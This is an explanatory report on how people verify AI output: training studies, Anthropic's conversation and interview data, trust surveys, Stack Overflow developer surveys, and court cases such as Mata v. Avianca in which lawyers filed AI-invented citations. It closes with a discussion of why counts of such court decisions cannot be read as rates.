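Training could help more than a warning if it taught people how to check. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching practical habits, such as challenging an unsatisfactory answer, as well as facts about how AI works. It also recommends judging courses by what pupils do, not only by what they report.

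Questionnaires can make training look more useful than it is. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained scored higher on an AI literacy test than a comparison group. They gained most in knowledge about data, but the two groups did not differ measurably on the items about recognising AI persuasion and influence. The trial in Pakistan also does not show whether the doctors' AI training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

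A good test of training would give trained and untrained people the same mix of right and wrong answers, and count how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. A course full of striking AI failures could easily teach people to reject everything, and they would then score well on a test that contained only wrong answers.

### Whether the effects last

The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, Kornowicz, and Jones and colleagues each took place in a single session, which lasted about 15 minutes in the meal experiment. People who use a tool every day might learn good habits from repeated prompts, or might start typing anything to get past them. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors as one way forcing can backfire.

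A 30-second wait before each of 40 answers also adds 20 minutes to a working day, and in the meal experiment forcing brought no measurable gain in overall performance. Employees who can choose another tool may switch. Forcing is easier to justify where wrong answers do much more damage than delays, and where staff know enough to use the extra time. Requiring users to write down a dose before they see the AI's figure gives pharmacists something to compare it with, but patients would only be guessing.

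## How people use and check AI outside the laboratory

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them. To find out how people check AI in their own work, researchers use conversations stored by AI companies, people's own accounts, and mistakes that became public. But a company can't see what its users do after they close the chat, people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and a mistake becomes public only if somebody notices it.

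### What users do during a conversation

The AI Fluency Index, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January. All of them contained several exchanges. A Claude model read each conversation and recorded which of 11 behaviours the user showed at least once. The framework behind the index lists 13 more, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, but users do those things outside the chat, where Anthropic can't observe them.

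Three of the 11 behaviours concern discernment. Users pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3% of conversations and questioned its reasoning in 15.8%. They checked facts in 8.7%, the lowest rate of the 11 behaviours.

Users in the other 91.3% of conversations weren't necessarily careless about facts. Someone who wants a poem or a friendlier email has few facts to check, and someone who knows the subject can check a claim without saying so. The 8.7% figure could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly recorded a fact check in only 3% of the conversations that had none, about a third of the recorded checks would be mistakes. Anthropic found that the rates were stable from day to day and across six languages, but consistent mistakes would also produce stable rates.

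Anthropic compared conversations by whether users simply accepted Claude's first reply and by whether Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users asked for changes or built on Claude's replies in 85.7% of conversations, and Claude produced artifacts in 12.3%.

| Behaviour | User built on replies | User didn't | Claude made an artifact | It didn't |
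|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Checked facts | not given | not given | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users who built on Claude's replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning, and Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and ask follow-up questions. But the two behaviours overlap, because a user who asks Claude to justify an answer has already declined to accept the first reply and move on. Longer conversations also give users more chances to question the reasoning at least once. If they did so in 3.2% of their messages, a six-message conversation would contain at least one such question 17.7% of the time. The whole difference could therefore arise even if follow-up questions didn't make anyone more critical. A difficult task might also lead people both to keep talking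 and to ask for reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are only correlations.

The lower rates of checking in conversations with artifacts are harder to dismiss. Users built on Claude's replies in 94.1% of these conversations, compared with 84.5% of the others, so they weren't simply leaving early. They also gave more instructions at the start, but checked facts about 40% less often, a difference too large to be chance in a sample this size.

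Anthropic offers several explanations. A polished document may look finished, so users see no need to question it. Artifacts may also involve fewer facts, as when someone designs the layout of an app. Or users may check them elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. In that case the log would be misleading, because it records users asking Claude whether a program is right but not users running it, which is usually a better test. To test whether polish itself makes people less careful, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to see the same content, with the same errors, as either a finished document or plain text in the chat, and then count the errors they caught.

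### Checks outside the conversation

In *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic looked for these missing checks by interviewing 129 people who had registered for its course on working with AI. An AI interviewer built on Claude asked them to describe recent work and how they had judged Claude's output, and 94 of them finished the interview. A language model then sorted the answers into themes, and a person reviewed at least a tenth of each theme.

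Of the 129, 51% described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a test or another person. Anthropic's summary calls this what checking "usually" means, but that is only about 66 people, all of whom had signed up to get better at using AI. Some of the others may have made such checks without mentioning them.

These figures can't be used to correct the 8.7% in the logs, because the interviews counted people and the index counted conversations. Someone who looks something up in one conversation out of ten could count as a checker in the interviews, but nine of their ten conversations in the logs would show no checking.

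Ten accounts described asking a second AI to check the first, but the interviews don't show how independent the two were.

Sixty-two people named something that made checking difficult, most often that they didn't know enough about the subject. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice. Participants were also more confident that they knew when to check (3.9 out of 5) than that they could judge whether an answer was correct (3.7) or complete (3.5). This is the novice's problem that Goldman described. It suggests that the models of checking are incomplete when they treat every obstacle as added time or effort, since a beginner may be unable to recognise a bad program however long they look at it.

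Anthropic had expected lack of time to be the main obstacle. However, the interviews were voluntary and unpaid, so people short of time were probably the least likely to take part.

The interviews contained 18 substantial accounts of missing one of Claude's errors, and half of the people who gave them said the experience had changed how they worked. Some began asking Claude to quote its source before making a recommendation, and others began approving each step of a long task instead of reviewing only at the end. Similarly, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted their trust only when they learned that the AI had been wrong. The interviews can't show how many errors went unnoticed, because people could only describe the ones they eventually discovered.

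Anthropic paid for both studies and sells the product they examine. The second study also promotes an add-on that prompts users to check Claude's work, but Anthropic mentions only preliminary evidence for it from a few companies.

### What employees report

Surveys reach many more people, including those who would never take a course on AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region as far as possible. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting group KPMG funded the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently.

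In the survey, two thirds of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. When asked how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The two thirds therefore include people who did this once or twice. In answer to a similar question, 56% said they had made at least one mistake in their work because of AI.

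Neither figure measures over-reliance, since the survey doesn't show whether the output was wrong. Not checking can also be sensible. An employee who asks for ten possible titles for a presentation loses little if one is bad, so checking would waste time under the rule for a single rational user. About half of employees said they regularly engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it. Someone who checks the important things but not the rest could truthfully give both answers. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that people may understate behaviour that makes them look bad, even in an anonymous survey.

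In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. The researchers suggest that experience of AI's errors led to a "healthy recalibration". That is possible, but the survey didn't measure how reliable the tools were. The tools may well have improved over that period, in which case trust could have moved further from the level their reliability justified.

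### What software developers mean by trust

Software developers can often test an AI's output by running it, so they are better placed than most people to trust AI only where they can check it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
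| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's figures can't show whether developers' trust in AI has risen, because its two surveys asked different questions. Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that mention some trust and reports that 87% of developers now trust AI to some degree, a "huge increase" from 31% the year before. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", on a scale from high trust to high distrust, and reported that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the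 87% but might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

The most popular answer in 2026 is also hard to interpret. It refers to output that a developer *can* easily verify, and some may skip the check because they know they could do it. Under the models that define trust as checking less often, a developer who always checks is distrustful and one who never checks is trusting, yet both could choose this answer.

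Developers' use of AI is consistent with a preference for work they can check. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who use AI have it write code in areas they already know, and 61% have it find bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or fix live systems, where a mistake can affect customers before anyone catches it. This pattern could also reflect company rules or the limits of the tools.

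Of the respondents, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for an AI to cite sources. Stack Overflow presents this as an answer to how people verify AI output, but people can value citations without opening them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a shorter survey on how developers learn, found that only 1% used AI alone and 58% used it alongside technical documentation. Developers therefore have something to check the AI against, but the survey doesn't show that they use it for checking.

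Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The company also has an interest in the results. It sells the questions and answers that programmers post on its site to AI developers as verified knowledge, so it benefits if people believe AI needs reliable human sources.

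### Whether people trust AI more when it is regulated

The game models of conditional trust assume that users adopt AI when its regulator does its job and refuse it otherwise. Gillespie and colleagues asked about regulation in two ways, and neither set of answers strongly supports this assumption.

Respondents who thought existing laws and safeguards for AI were adequate tended to trust AI much more, with a correlation of 0.67, which corresponds to about 45% of the variation in trust. In a statistical model that also included expected benefits, perceived risks and knowledge of AI, the best predictor of trust was a combination of belief in safeguards and confidence in the institutions that use AI.

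However, the survey's measures of trust in AI and belief in safeguards overlap. One of the four statements about safeguards was that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Anyone who trusts AI is likely to agree with that, whatever they think of the law. Trust could also lead people to believe in the safeguards, since people who like a technology may assume that someone is overseeing it.

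Only 17% of respondents were aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, but an average of 43% agreed that safeguards were adequate. At least 26% must therefore have considered the safeguards adequate without knowing of any such measure. In the game models, by contrast, users can see whether a particular regulator enforces the rules.

The European Union had already adopted its AI Act when the survey took place, yet only 5% of people in the Czech Republic knew of any rules on AI. In Finland, Sweden, Ireland, France and Germany, a third or fewer thought the safeguards were adequate. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply, so this is weak evidence about how people would respond to a law that regulators were visibly enforcing.

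Gillespie and colleagues also asked people what would make them "more willing to trust an AI system". Of the eight measures listed, the right to opt out of having one's data used was chosen most often, by 86%. Laws or policies on responsible use were chosen by 84%, and assurance by an independent third party came last at 74%. KPMG sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in that last figure. Large majorities chose all eight measures, so it is hard to tell from the answers what would change people's behaviour. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and they did not have to say how much more they would trust the system.

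People's use of AI seems to depend less on regulation than they say it does. In the survey, 66% of respondents used AI at least every few months, while on average 57% disagreed or were unsure that safeguards were adequate, so at least 23% must have used AI without believing that it was adequately regulated. Strict conditional trusters would not have used it. These people may have decided that a chatbot is harmless enough to use without a good regulator, which would be sensible for many tasks, but in that case their use gives regulators no reason to improve.

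A survey experiment could test the assumption more directly. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer questions about one of four kinds of AI, such as systems for diagnosing disease or choosing job applicants. They could also have told some people, chosen at random, that a regulator had inspected the system, and told others that the regulator had failed to inspect it. The second message matters because the models depend on users withdrawing their trust when a regulator does nothing. The experiment would also need to offer people a real system to use or refuse, because people's stated willingness to use a system is a poor guide to whether they will use it.

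### A court filing with six invented cases

Public failures can show who had a chance to catch an error and why they didn't. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. As Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge's ruling explains in detail how this happened.

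1. One lawyer used ChatGPT to look for earlier cases that supported his argument, and it supplied six that didn't exist. When he couldn't find a case elsewhere, he assumed that ChatGPT had access to something he lacked. He later testified that he hadn't realised it could invent cases.
2. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was.
3. A colleague signed the brief, because the first lawyer wasn't admitted to practise in that court. The colleague didn't read the cases.
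4. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases, couldn't find most of them and told the court.
5. The judge searched as well, also without success, and ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had written. They explained where the cases had come from only after the judge threatened them with sanctions.

The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Looking up a case takes a lawyer with the right database a few minutes, and the possible loss was large, so by the rule for a single rational user both lawyers should have checked. The first lawyer's failed search was a warning, but he trusted ChatGPT enough to explain it away. ChatGPT's "yes" to his question was almost no evidence, because a model that invents a case can just as easily confirm it. The colleague's signature was supposed to be an independent safeguard, but the colleague relied on the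 first lawyer much as the first lawyer had relied on ChatGPT.

The other side discovered that the cases were false, having both the ability to look them up and a reason to want them to be false. Most people who receive AI-written work have no such opponent to check it. If the same text had gone into an internal memo or a letter to a client, the false cases might never have been discovered.

Looking up citations also catches only the simplest errors. Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that makes free tools for checking legal work against court records, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A database can show that a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and judging whether the argument is wise takes legal skill. People without a lawyer can look up a case but may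 struggle with the other two checks.

Some lawyers still cite cases invented by AI, despite plenty of warning since 2023. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented precedent in the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. This case suggests that warnings about chatbots have limits, because people using a search engine may not think of themselves as using AI.

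Switching to specialist software doesn't remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The library also mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule works somewhat like cognitive forcing, since it makes lawyers stop when they might otherwise just sign. But the filing in *Mata* already required a signature, and the colleague signed without reading the cases.

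### Why a count of failures doesn't give a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in the database in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The database therefore grew by an average of about 87 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and about 152 a month in 2026.

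Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so this count can't be converted into the share of those filings that contain invented cases. 2,184 would be 2.2% of 100,000 filings, but 0.02% of ten million. In the controlled studies of clinicians, by contrast, researchers knew how many wrong recommendations each doctor had seen, so they could calculate the share that doctors accepted.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only judicial decisions, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. But it also includes some decisions in which a party alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it.

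The growth could reflect wider use of AI, less careful users, more alert judges or a better-known database. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection is the main reason, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers rarely return to closed cases, so an invented citation that nobody noticed in 2023 would probably still be undiscovered, even if courts are more alert now.

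Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may check less because they lack legal training and access to databases, but they may also use AI more often or face opponents who look up every citation. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. That would also happen if chatbots were the most widely used tools but no more likely than others to invent a case.

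The total also depends on which cases are included. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom in October. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau looked only at judgments published in 2026, but it also included problems with AI other than fake citations. In one case, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a statement for a victim's mother and asked for text that would make a judge weep. A search for fake citations would not have found this case, because the problem was that a machine had written what should have been the mother's own words.

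Researchers could estimate how often court filings cite nonexistent cases by taking a random sample of filings and looking up every citation. Software could check whether each case exists, and people could then examine the citations it failed to find. Running the same search on filings from before ChatGPT's release would show how often lawyers made such errors without AI. These searches would miss errors that people caught before filing, which researchers could count only with access to drafts.
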